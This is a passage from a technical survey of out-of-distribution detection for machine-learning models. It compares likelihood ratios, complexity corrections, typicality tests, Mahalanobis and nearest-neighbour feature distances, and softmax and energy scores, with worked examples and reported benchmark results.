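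The argument assumes that the density of familiar images is positive everywhere. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath blame the failures on estimation error and assume that this density is zero for unfamiliar images. A density of zero stays zero under any change of coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight Gaussian noise in the images would make the density positive everywhere.

### Subtracting a background model

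The ratio requires $p(x \mid \text{OOD})$, which engineers seldom know. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, replace it with a second model trained on damaged copies of the familiar data. They assume that each input consists of two independent parts, a background part $x_B$ and a semantic part $x_S$ that carries the patterns specific to the familiar data, so that $p(x) = p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$. In a picture of a shirt, for instance, the background is the black area around the shirt.

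The method begins with an ordinary density model, $p_\theta$, trained on the familiar data. The researchers then copy the training inputs and replace randomly chosen pixels or letters with other values, usually 10% to 20% of them. This destroys much of the semantic structure but leaves general statistics largely intact. A second model with the same design, $p_{\theta_0}$, trains on the damaged copies. The novelty score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

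$s(x) = \log p_{\theta_0}(x) - \log p_\theta(x)$.

If both models describe the background equally well, its contribution cancels. For example, suppose the first model, trained on clothing, gives a handwritten digit a log-likelihood of −300 for the background and −500 for the strokes, and gives a shirt −600 for the background and −900 for the garment. The totals are −800 for the digit and −1,500 for the shirt, so this model assigns the digit the higher likelihood. The second model gives the same figures for the backgrounds, but −520 for the strokes and −1,300 for the garment. The novelty scores are then −20 for the digit and −400 for the shirt, which correctly ranks the digit as more novel.

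Ren and colleagues developed the method to identify bacteria from short stretches of DNA. A classifier can only name bacteria known when it was trained, but an estimated 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to unknown ones. The researchers treated 10 classes discovered before 2011 as familiar and 60 classes discovered after 2016 as unfamiliar. The likelihood from a single model separated them with an AUROC of only 0.626, partly because it depended heavily on the proportion of G and C bases in a sequence, which varies widely among bacteria and is a poor guide to whether a class is new. Subtracting the background model raised the AUROC to 0.755, compared with 0.697 for the best classifier-based detector they tried. Classes that were genetically closer to the familiar ones were harder to detect.

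The improvement on images was much larger. For a PixelCNN++ model trained on clothing, the AUROC for handwritten digits rose from 0.089 to 0.994. For a model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, the AUROC for SVHN house numbers rose from 0.095 to 0.930. The damaged copies are not enough on their own, since a classifier trained to distinguish clothing from damaged clothing reached only 0.455 on the digits.

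The researchers used other unfamiliar data to choose how much damage to apply. They used 60 classes discovered between 2011 and 2016 for the DNA, images of letters for the clothing, and greyscale versions of its own photographs for CIFAR-10. They report that simulated unfamiliar data can also work, but either way someone has to decide what the examples should look like.

### Correcting for complexity

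Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, use an ordinary file compressor instead of training a second model. Like Lu and colleagues, they found that density models favour simple images. When they averaged the pixels of random noise over increasingly large blocks, the likelihood rose steadily. The size of the compressed file alone separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 0.077, about as bad as the 0.083 from Glow's likelihood.

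Their method compresses each image without loss, for example as a PNG file, and divides the number of bits by the number of values in the image to get its complexity $L(x)$. The novelty score subtracts this from the model's negative log-likelihood, also in bits per dimension:

$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$.

Suppose the model needs 1.2 bits per dimension for a plain unfamiliar image and 2.2 for a familiar photograph. On likelihood alone, the photograph seems more novel. If the compressor needs 1.5 bits for the plain image and 3.5 for the photograph, subtracting these from the model's figures gives scores of −0.3 and −1.3, which make the plain image the more novel. The model needs far fewer bits than the compressor for the photograph because it has learned about such images, but only slightly fewer for the plain image.

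The score $S$ is also a likelihood ratio. A compressor produces shorter files for images to which it implicitly assigns higher probability, so we can treat a file of $L$ bits as implying a probability of $2^{-L}$. The compressor thus serves as a general model of images, and $S$ compares it with the specialised model.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and the FLIF compressor, the complexity correction raised the AUROC from 0.083 to 0.950 for house numbers, from 0.621 to 0.863 for celebrity faces, and from 0.609 to 0.931 for traffic signs. The AUROC was lower for two other collections of small photographs, reaching 0.736 on CIFAR-100 and 0.716 on TinyImageNet. With PixelCNN++ in place of Glow, it was only 0.535 on CIFAR-100 and 0.589 on TinyImageNet, and the TinyImageNet score was lower than without the correction. Both collections share some kinds of animals and vehicles with CIFAR-10, so a perfect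 score would not be appropriate.

Detection performance can depend heavily on the choice of compressor. For a Glow model trained on images of clothing, the AUROC for detecting handwritten digits was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 (no better than guessing) with JPEG2000. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) describes a version of the complexity correction for diffusion models.

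### Other models and other images

*Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (Cai and Li, 2022) tested the background model and the complexity correction with three kinds of density model trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the resulting AUROCs for house numbers and for LSUN, a collection of scene photographs.

| Density model | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood alone | Background model | Complexity correction |
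|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | House numbers | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.88 |
| Glow | Scenes | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| PixelCNN++ | House numbers | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| PixelCNN++ | Scenes | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Variational autoencoder | House numbers | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| Variational autoencoder | Scenes | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.17 |

The background model again succeeded on house numbers with PixelCNN++, the kind of model Ren and colleagues had used, but failed with the other two models. Even with PixelCNN++, it scored only 0.09 on handwritten digits. Across the experiment's nine unfamiliar collections, it averaged 0.16 with Glow, compared with 0.22 for likelihood alone.

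The complexity correction worked on house numbers with all three models but worsened detection of scenes, which likelihood alone had detected well. With the variational autoencoder, it also reduced the AUROC for random noise from 1.00 to 0.17. Complex images make large files, so the correction subtracts a lot from their scores. If it subtracts too much, complex unfamiliar images look familiar. Cai and Li attribute the failures to the use of file size, which only approximates complexity.

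They also trained a variational autoencoder on celebrity faces and tested it on photographs of plants and animals, places and textures. Likelihood alone had an average AUROC of 0.95. The complexity correction left it unchanged, and the background model lowered it to 0.90. Adding a correction because of the house-number failure may therefore fail to improve detection, or make it worse, on the images a system receives in use.

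Cai and Li's remedy keeps the complexity correction and adds a channel containing the outlines of objects. This raised the average AUROC for all three kinds of model, including an increase from 0.80 to 0.91 for the variational autoencoder. But with Glow, the AUROC for scenes fell further, from 0.21 to 0.11.

### Testing batches for typicality

A typicality test needs no second model. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, test whether a group of inputs has roughly the likelihood that the training data have. They first compute the average negative log-likelihood of the training inputs, $\hat{H}$, as an estimate of the model's entropy. For a batch of $M$ new inputs, the novelty score is the distance between the batch's average and this figure:

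$\hat{\epsilon} = \left| \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - \hat{H} \right|$.

The test computes scores for many batches of the same size, drawn from familiar data kept out of training, and sets its threshold at the value that 99% of these scores do not exceed. If a new batch scores higher, the test flags the whole batch.

Batches help because averages vary less than single values. Suppose familiar images average 3.5 bits per dimension with a standard deviation of 0.6, and unfamiliar images average 2.4. A single image at 2.4 is less than two standard deviations from the familiar average, which is not very unusual. The average of 25 familiar images has a standard deviation of 0.12, so a batch that averages 2.4 is about nine standard deviations away.

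With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of two-image batches of house numbers and every ten-image batch, while flagging 1% of familiar batches. With the model trained on clothing, it flagged 14% of two-image batches of handwritten digits and every ten-image batch.

Larger batches do not help when the likelihoods overlap. With a PixelCNN trained on clothing, the test flagged only 1% of 25-image batches of letters, while wrongly flagging 5% of clothing batches. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. With Glow trained on celebrity faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR images were closer to the training average than those of new faces, so no threshold could reject the CIFAR images and still accept the faces. Nalisnick and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of using the distribution of likelihoods.

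A system that refers individual decisions usually has one input at a time. Serrà and colleagues tried a simple typicality test for single inputs, scoring each image by how far its log-likelihood is from the average in either direction. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC for house numbers, the best-known failure, from 0.083 to 0.845, but lowered it for celebrity faces from 0.621 to 0.458.

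Waiting for a batch to fill up delays every decision in it. If the system acts in the meantime, the referral comes too late for the first cases. The experiments also used batches of entirely familiar or entirely unfamiliar inputs, whereas a hospital might receive one strange X-ray among nine ordinary ones. In the example above, one unfamiliar image in ten would shift the batch's average by 0.11, well within the normal variation of 0.19. Even if the test flagged the batch, it would not show which X-ray was strange. Batch tests are better suited to detecting a change in a whole source, such as when a hospital replaces its scanner.

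The test also treats a batch as familiar unless there is evidence otherwise. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that a safety-critical system should instead require evidence of familiarity, but such a test would need additional data to represent unfamiliar inputs. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) also start from the typical set but propose a different outlier test. They take its success as a sign that a model can be sound even when its likelihoods fail to identify outliers.

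### The second distribution as an assumption

Zhang and Wischik argue that the likelihood ratio is the principled method, not a repair to likelihood, as researchers often present it. They treat likelihood alone as the special case in which $p(x \mid \text{OOD})$ is constant. On their account, the methods differ mainly in their proxy for the unfamiliar distribution. Ren and colleagues use damaged training data, and Serrà and colleagues use inputs that compress well. A detector that flags inputs when a classifier is undecided also fits this scheme, with a proxy that favours ambiguous inputs, though Zhang and Wischik know of no work on what this distribution would look like.

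The Neyman–Pearson lemma guarantees the best result only against the distribution that appears in the ratio. In Li and colleagues' example, a ratio built for unfamiliar inputs centred on 2 is the best possible detector of those inputs, but it would rate inputs centred on −2 as more familiar than the familiar data, with an AUROC of 0.08. Le Lan and Dinh, who favour ratios because they do not depend on coordinates, also say that the method needs "an explicit guess" about how anomalies are distributed. Zhang and Wischik leave open how well a proxy chosen for one kind of unfamiliar data works on others, and Cai and Li's results suggest that it can work very badly.

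Real data can make the guess about unfamiliar inputs more realistic. *FLatS* (2023) describes a ratio-based text detector that uses a public corpus such as Wikipedia to represent unfamiliar text. Zhang and Wischik note that real images have worked better as proxies than altered training images, and they suspect this is because the real images resemble the test images more closely or overlap with them. If so, part of the improvement comes from correctly guessing what the test images would be like. Ren and colleagues could tune their DNA detector on bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016 and expect later discoveries to be somewhat similar. Engineers who want a system to refer unanticipated situations to humans have no comparable sample to tune it on.

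## Distance in a network's feature space

Distance-based detectors measure how far a new input is from the training data, using a classifier's features instead of raw pixels. This distance is the novelty score. A classifier usually has a few hundred or a few thousand of these features, which training has shaped to tell the classes apart. Most distance-based detectors don't require retraining the classifier, so engineers can add one to a network that somebody else trained.

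### Mahalanobis distance

In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) scored an input by the Mahalanobis distance from its features to the average features of the nearest class. This distance scales the difference in each direction by the spread of the training data in that direction. Ordinary, or Euclidean, distance would be the simplest score, but a class usually varies more in some directions than in others, and a large difference in a direction of wide variation can be normal.

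Their method passes the training images through the network and averages the features of each class $c$ to get its centre, $\mu_c$. It then computes one covariance matrix, $\Sigma$, from the differences between the training images and their own class centres. For a new input with features $z$, the novelty score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

$s(x) = \min_c \, (z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c)$.

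Suppose a class is centred on (0, 0) in two unrelated features, with a standard deviation of 4 in the first and 1 in the second. The points (4, 0) and (0, 4) are both 4 units from the centre, but the first scores $4^2/4^2 = 1$ and the second $4^2/1^2 = 16$. If the features follow bell curves, about 32% of the class lies at least 4 units from the centre in the first feature, but only about one member in 16,000 lies that far out in the second.

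The covariance matrix also accounts for features that rise and fall together. If two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the point (1, 1) scores 1.05, while the point (1, −1) scores 20 because its values are ordinary individually but unusual in combination.

The Mahalanobis distance measures density if each class is a Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$, because the log density of a class at $z$ is then a constant minus half the squared distance. Lee and colleagues justify this assumption by showing that a model with Gaussian classes and a shared covariance produces class probabilities of the same form as a softmax classifier. The features of a softmax classifier could therefore be Gaussian, but many other arrangements of features are compatible with the same classifier.

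With a network trained on CIFAR-10 and a threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images (FPR@95), 67.5% of SVHN house numbers passed as familiar when the score was the highest softmax probability, and 45.5% passed when it was the Mahalanobis distance. Lee and colleagues then altered each image slightly to bring it closer to its nearest class before scoring it, and combined distances from several layers of the network. These two additions cut the figure to 3.6% and accounted for most of the improvement.

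### Subtracting the common directions

The Mahalanobis distance does worse when unfamiliar images resemble familiar ones. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) took a network trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and tested it on CIFAR-10, whose classes are different but similar. They split the distance into contributions from separate directions in feature space. In the 120 directions where the features varied most, the unfamiliar images lay further out than the familiar ones. The two groups looked alike in the remaining directions, which made up a large part of the total distance, so the AUROC was only 0.75.

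For example, suppose a novel input lies 5 standard deviations from the nearest class centre in one useful direction and is unremarkable in 1,000 others. The useful direction adds about 25 to its score. The others add about 1,000 to the score of every input, familiar or not, with a standard deviation of about 45. The AUROC is then about 0.65, although the useful direction alone would give almost 1.

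The remedy is the relative Mahalanobis distance. It fits one more Gaussian to all the training features together, ignoring their classes, and subtracts the squared distance $\mathrm{MD}_0$ to that Gaussian from the squared distance $\mathrm{MD}_c$ to each class:

$s(x) = \min_c \, [\mathrm{MD}_c(z) - \mathrm{MD}_0(z)]$.

The class Gaussian and the overall Gaussian are nearly the same in directions that do not separate the classes, so their contributions to the score cancel. In directions that do, the overall Gaussian is much wider, so it subtracts little from the score. The score is a likelihood ratio in feature space, with the overall Gaussian as the background model.

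This raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.53 to 0.69 on the DNA of newly discovered bacteria. The DNA experiment also showed that a better classifier can make the plain distance worse. As training continued, accuracy on new sequences from familiar bacteria rose from 82% to 86%, while the AUROC of the plain distance fell from 0.66 to 0.53. The relative distance improved along with the accuracy.

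### Nearest neighbours

A Gaussian can describe a class poorly. Suppose the features of a class form a ring with a radius of 1. Their average is at the empty center of the ring, so an input there has a Mahalanobis distance of 0 and looks more familiar than any training example, even though the closest training example is 1 unit away.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, use the distance to actual training examples. They scale each feature vector to length 1 and store the vectors for the training set. The novelty score of a new input is its distance to the $k$-th closest stored vector, with $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10. A large $k$ stops one or two stray training images from making an unfamiliar input look familiar. The method assumes no particular shape for the classes, and statistical tests on their network's features rejected the Gaussian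 assumption for every class.

They compared the two distances on the same network, trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives FPR@95, for which lower is better.

| Unfamiliar images | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 9.2% | 28.0% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 67.7% | 18.5% |
| Scenes (iSUN) | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Textures | 23.2% | 26.7% |
| Places | 83.5% | 47.8% |
| Average | 37.9% | 29.2% |

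The nearest-neighbour distance has the better average because it avoids the two worst failures, but the Mahalanobis distance is better on three of the five collections. Both improved when training explicitly pulled images of the same class together and pushed different classes apart, with averages of 11.1% for nearest neighbours and 16.5% for a Mahalanobis method.

On other networks, the Mahalanobis distance has outperformed nearest neighbours. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested 44 networks that classify ImageNet photographs and found an average FPR@95 of 42.5% for the Mahalanobis distance and 48.9% for nearest neighbours. The Mahalanobis figure ranged from 19.7% to 95.5% depending on the network, so one network's result does little to predict another's.

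### Later refinements

Müller and Hein trace much of this variation to the lengths (norms) of the feature vectors. If features with 1,024 dimensions were Gaussian, the lengths within a class would be almost constant. In networks where the Mahalanobis distance performed badly, the lengths varied widely, and inputs with longer feature vectors got higher novelty scores whether or not they were familiar. An image of a single colour activates the network only weakly, so its feature vector is short and the image can be mistaken for a familiar one.

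Their remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing anything else, as Sun and colleagues had done for nearest neighbours. This lowered the average FPR@95 of the Mahalanobis distance from 42.5% to 34.9% and helped 41 of the 44 networks. One network that had failed 10 of 17 tests on simple synthetic images passed all 17 after the change.

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, adjust how much length matters by dividing each feature vector by its length raised to a power $\beta$. With $\beta = 0$ nothing changes, with $\beta = 1$ every length becomes 1, and with $\beta = 0.5$ a length of 100 becomes 10. They choose $\beta$ for each network using only familiar data, which usually works better than leaving length unchanged or removing it completely.

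*MahaVar* (2026) adds a measure of how much an input's distances to each class vary. A familiar input tends to lie close to one class and far from the others, while an unfamiliar input's distances can be more even. According to *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), training examples with extreme features can lie closer to unfamiliar inputs than to ordinary familiar ones, so near-OOD inputs get low novelty scores. It proposes a method that limits the influence of these training examples.

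### When all distances look alike

Distances also become more similar as dimensions are added. The distance between two points drawn from a standard Gaussian averages 1.8 in two dimensions, with a standard deviation of 0.9. In 2,048 dimensions, the number of features in the widely used network ResNet-50, it averages 64 with a standard deviation of 1. *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) cites a 2001 result that the ratio between the distances to a point's farthest and nearest neighbours approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows.

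*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) reports the same narrowing for standardised Gaussian, uniform, heavy-tailed and sparse data, and reports that, as a result, small disturbances, even rounding errors, can change which stored examples are closest. *DOD* (2025) describes a further problem with the Mahalanobis distance when there are more features than training examples. With 500 images and 2,048 features, for instance, the images can vary in at most 499 directions around their average. The covariance matrix then has no inverse, so the distance is undefined unless engineers alter the matrix.

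High dimension can also help detection, because small differences in many directions add up. In 2,048 dimensions, points from a standard Gaussian lie about 45.3 from the centre, with a standard deviation of 0.7. If an unfamiliar source has a spread 10% larger in every direction, its points lie about 49.8 from the centre, more than six standard deviations further out. In two dimensions, a single point would not be enough to tell the sources apart. A large difference in only one direction, though, is hidden by the variation in thousands of irrelevant ones. Real features vary in far fewer directions than they have dimensions, so their distances are less alike than those of Gaussian noise.

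### Features that the classifier never learned

Refining the distance measure cannot help if familiar and unfamiliar inputs have the same features. Li and colleagues trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks), which it learned to classify with 95% accuracy. They then showed it images of dogs, whose features overlapped almost completely with those of the cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Fur, legs and a face are enough to distinguish a cat from an aeroplane or a truck, so the network did not need to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

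Li and colleagues tested whether larger networks have the same problem, using four networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and three unfamiliar collections: textures, the plants and animals of iNaturalist, and ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs of objects outside those classes. For each combination of network and collection, they trained an oracle, a linear classifier that learns from the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, and tested whether it could separate new ones. No real detector has this advantage, yet the oracle still could not clearly separate the harder collections from the familiar images. They call the remaining gap, 1 minus the oracle's AUROC, irreducible error. The oracle's boundary is flat, so a classifier with a curved one might reduce this error somewhat.

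Ordinary detectors did worse than the oracle, and much of the difference came from irrelevant directions in the feature space. The researchers used both the familiar and the unfamiliar images to reduce the features to between 32 and 256 directions, and kept whichever number worked best. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, a newer type of image network, it almost closed the gap to the oracle.

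But the best directions differed from one unfamiliar collection to another. In one vision transformer, the 32 directions that improved detection of ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist. An engineer who does not know what the unfamiliar inputs will be therefore cannot know which directions to keep. The relative Mahalanobis distance is meant to identify the useful directions from familiar data alone. It improved detection of ImageNet-OOD in the older networks, but in the vision transformers it made little difference or made detection worse.

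Other results support this. Ren and colleagues found the useful information in the directions with the greatest variance, whereas Janiak and colleagues found that one vision transformer detected unfamiliar images best when using mainly its low-variance directions. Li and colleagues improved detection by simplifying a density model of ImageNet features, in effect replacing the Mahalanobis distance with the Euclidean distance, which treats all directions equally. On CIFAR-10, however, Lee and colleagues had found that the Mahalanobis distance worked better. The covariance matrix describes how familiar inputs differ from one another, but an unfamiliar input may differ from them in some other way.

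The dogs and cats example illustrates a limit on every detector of this kind: if two inputs have the same features, any score computed from those features is the same for both. Training rewards a classifier only for distinctions that help with its task, so it may discard others, and no distance between features can recover them. Scores based on the classifier's confidence have the same limit, because the classifier computes its logits from these features.

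*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a network can discard when all its training images are of one kind, such as tissue slides or satellite images. Tissue slides share a general look that doesn't help tell one class from another, so training does little to make the network represent it. In the extreme case, the features of $C$ classes vary in only $C - 1$ directions, just enough to keep the class centres apart. A ResNet-50 trained on four classes of yoga images had 2,048 features, but they varied in effectively 4.5 directions. With networks like these, more than half the images from a completely different domain could pass as familiar when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images (the FPR@95 measure).

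In most of the tests, the unfamiliar images still stood out slightly more than the familiar ones in the suppressed directions. Some of the information had survived, but it was too faint for the usual distance measures to detect. A detector that gave these directions more weight might recover a distinction that training has only weakened, but its designers would have to know which directions those are.

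### Broad pretraining

A network trained on many kinds of images is likely to represent more distinctions between them. Engineers often fine-tune such a network, which means training it further on their own data. When Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, the plain Mahalanobis distance detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for a different network trained from scratch. Another pretrained network reached only 0.81. On the bacterial DNA, pretraining on genomic data raised the AUROC of the relative distance only from 0.69 to 0.72.

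The table uses Müller and Hein's results to compare networks of the same design. It gives the average FPR@95 of their length-adjusted Mahalanobis distance for networks trained only on ImageNet and for networks first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with many more categories.

| Network | ImageNet only | ImageNet-21k first |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 37.5% | 21.0% |
| SwinV2-B | 40.1% | 26.7% |
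| DeiT3-B16 | 46.7% | 32.5% |

Pretraining on images with captions also lets a detector compare an image with words. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods that use CLIP, a network that maps images and texts into a shared feature space. Some of these methods collect a long list of names for things outside the familiar classes and check whether an image lies closer to one of them than to any familiar name. A food classifier could then recognise a selfie by how close the image is to the word "face", even though its own training data contained no selfies.

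Pretrained networks may do better partly because they have already seen the supposedly unfamiliar images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k were much better at detecting images from ImageNet-OOD, which is drawn from that larger collection, while their accuracy on the familiar classes hardly changed. The measurements used confidence scores, but the concern applies equally to distances. For a user, the improvement is real as long as novel inputs resemble something in the pretraining data, but it is weaker evidence that the network will detect inputs that resemble nothing in either collection.

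Pretraining can also preserve distinctions that don't suit the task. Yang and colleagues tested DINOv2, a network trained on varied images without class labels, on their specialised collections. Using its features, a detector mistook only 1.09% of images from other domains for familiar ones, but 81.21% of images from new classes within the same domain. In a hospital, such a detector might easily catch a photograph of a foot among tissue slides but miss a disease that wasn't among its known classes. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on one of the specialised collections helped it separate the classes but gradually removed the other distinctions.

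Their remedy also trains the classifier to reproduce the part of DINOv2's features that does not separate the classes. This raised the effective number of directions in which the yoga network's features varied from 4.5 to 47. Across eight collections, FPR@95 for images from other domains fell by an average of 11.6 percentage points with the Mahalanobis distance and 12.9 with nearest neighbours, and detection of new classes within the domain stayed the same or improved slightly.

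Networks gain the missing distinctions only slowly as they get larger. Li and colleagues compared twelve networks of different sizes on ImageNet-OOD, up to the largest version of DINOv2, which had been trained on images from across the internet. That version's irreducible error was still above 5%, even though the oracle had been trained on examples of the images it had to detect. The best of six ordinary detectors, which had no such examples, did considerably worse.

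## Softmax confidence and energy scores

The simplest novelty scores use only a classifier's logits. They need no density model or stored training features, so engineers can add them to any classifier with almost no extra work. The two best known are softmax confidence and energy, and *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) still treats both as standard baselines for new detectors.

### Maximum softmax probability

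The novelty score in Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline is 1 minus the softmax confidence, which is the highest class probability:

$s(x) = 1 - \max_k p(k \mid x)$,

so a top probability of 94% gives a score of 0.06.

Softmax confidence can be badly wrong as a probability and still rank inputs usefully. When Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a digit classifier on letters in printed typefaces, its average confidence was 92%. Its confidence on digits was usually even higher, so the AUROC was 0.85. A threshold of 80% would have let most of the letters through, so engineers have to set the threshold based on the classifier's confidence on familiar inputs.

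Hendrycks and Gimpel used the same score to detect unfamiliar inputs and to predict errors on familiar ones. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, it separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.93, although the wrong answers had an average confidence of 80%.

### The energy score

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives one image the logits (10, 0, 0) and another (4, −6, −6). The first class leads by 10 in both cases, so its probability is 99.99% both times, even though its logit is much higher for the first image.

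Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps this information:

$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)/T}$,

where $f_k(x)$ is the logit for class $k$, $K$ is the number of classes and $T$ is an adjustable temperature. Liu and colleagues found that higher temperatures made familiar and unfamiliar images harder to tell apart, and recommend $T = 1$. For the first image, the sum is $e^{10} + 1 + 1 \approx 22{,}028$, whose logarithm is 10.0, so the energy is about −10. For the second, the sum is about 54.6 and the energy is about −4. Higher energy means less familiar, so the second image counts as more novel.

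Liu and colleagues report that a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 was almost equally confident about a CIFAR-10 photograph (1.0) and an SVHN house number (0.99), but the energies were −11.19 for the photograph and −7.11 for the house number.

The two scores can also give conflicting results for an image with two plausible classes. If the logits change from (10, 0, 0) to (10, 9, 0), confidence drops from 99.99% to 73%, which makes the image look more novel, but the energy falls slightly, from −10.0 to −10.3, which makes it look a little more familiar. The 2025 paper *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* attributes the difference to the sign each score gives to the lower logits. It found that the softmax sign suited ResNet-50d and the energy sign suited MobileNetV3.

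### Does energy measure density?

Liu and colleagues argue that energy is better founded than confidence because it tracks the density of the inputs. Any energy function defines a density if low energy stands for high density and the total is scaled to 1. With $T = 1$,

$p(x) = \dfrac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}$, so $\log p(x) = -E(x) - \log Z$,

where $Z$ is the sum of $e^{-E(x)}$ over all possible inputs. Nobody can compute $Z$ for images, but it is the same for every input and does not affect their order. Ranking inputs by energy is therefore the same as ranking them by this density, from highest to lowest. Confidence lacks this property, because its logarithm equals $E(x)$ plus the largest logit, which varies from input to input.

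However, ordinary training does not make $p(x)$ resemble the density of the training data. A classifier's usual loss is the negative log of the probability it gives to the correct class. Adding a number $c(x)$ to all of an input's logits multiplies every term in the softmax by $e^{c(x)}$, which cancels. The probabilities and the loss therefore stay the same, but the energy becomes $E(x) - c(x)$. In the example, adding 6 to each of the second image's logits turns (4, −6, −6) into (10, 0, 0) and lowers its energy from −4 to −10.

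Since $c(x)$ can be different for every input, classifiers with identical predictions and losses could rank inputs by energy in any order. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) calls this an extra degree of freedom in the logits and uses it to train a network that models the inputs as well as their labels. An ordinary classifier is trained only to predict labels, so although its energy defines a density, the loss gives no reason to expect that density to be high where the training data are.

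Energy often works anyway, because $c(x)$ is not random in real networks. The last layer computes the logits as weighted sums of the features, so an image that activates the features strongly tends to get a large top logit. But how reliably this happens depends on the training. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different methods. Some training methods that blend images narrowed the range of the largest logits and increased their overlap between familiar and unfamiliar images. The match between detector and training method accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did alone.

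Gursoy and Mansard point to the related problem that some classes get larger logits than others whatever the image shows. They subtract each class's average logit before computing the energy. This removes each class's fixed offset, but not a shift that varies between inputs.

### Training with an energy margin

Liu and colleagues also trained the energy directly. Their method needs a collection of sample outliers, for which they used 80 Million Tiny Images, a large set of pictures from the web, after removing the images that also appear in CIFAR. They fine-tuned the classifier with its usual loss plus a penalty:

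$L_{\text{energy}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\left[\max(0, E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[\max(0, m_{\text{out}} - E(x))^2\right]$.

The penalty applies to familiar images with energy above $m_{\text{in}}$ and to outliers with energy below $m_{\text{out}}$. If $m_{\text{in}} = -20$ and $m_{\text{out}} = -5$, a familiar image at −17 adds $3^2 = 9$ and an outlier at −9 adds $4^2 = 16$. A familiar image at −22 adds nothing. Because shifting the logits now changes the loss, training now constrains the energy.

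The main alternative was outlier exposure, an earlier method that trains a classifier to give every class the same probability when given an outlier. The table shows the 2020 results as the average FPR@95 over six unfamiliar collections, where lower is better.

| Method | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 51.0% | 80.4% |
| Energy | 33.0% | 73.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 37.1% | 54.0% |
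| Outlier exposure | 8.5% | 58.1% |
| Energy margin | 3.3% | 47.6% |

Without extra training, the energy score beat softmax confidence on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-100 it was well behind the Mahalanobis distance. Its advantage over confidence also depends on the measure. On CIFAR-10, switching from confidence to energy raised the average AUROC only from 0.909 to 0.919, and for textures AUROC fell from 0.885 to 0.852. Training with the energy margin gave the lowest figures and hardly changed the classifier's accuracy on familiar images.

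*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) derives what the margin method learns if training succeeds perfectly. The energy then depends only on the probability that an input comes from the familiar data rather than the sample outliers. It equals $m_{\text{in}}$ when that probability is 1 and $m_{\text{out}}$ when it is 0, and varies linearly in between. With margins of −20 and −5, an input equally likely to come from either has an energy of −12.5. The score is therefore equivalent to a likelihood ratio between the familiar data and the sample outliers, which serve as a guess about what unfamiliar inputs look like.

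### Uncertain labels and unfamiliar inputs

A classifier can be unsure how to label a familiar image, or confidently label one unlike any in its training data. Li and colleagues argue that scores based on logits measure uncertainty about the label, while out-of-distribution detection requires measuring uncertainty about where the input came from.

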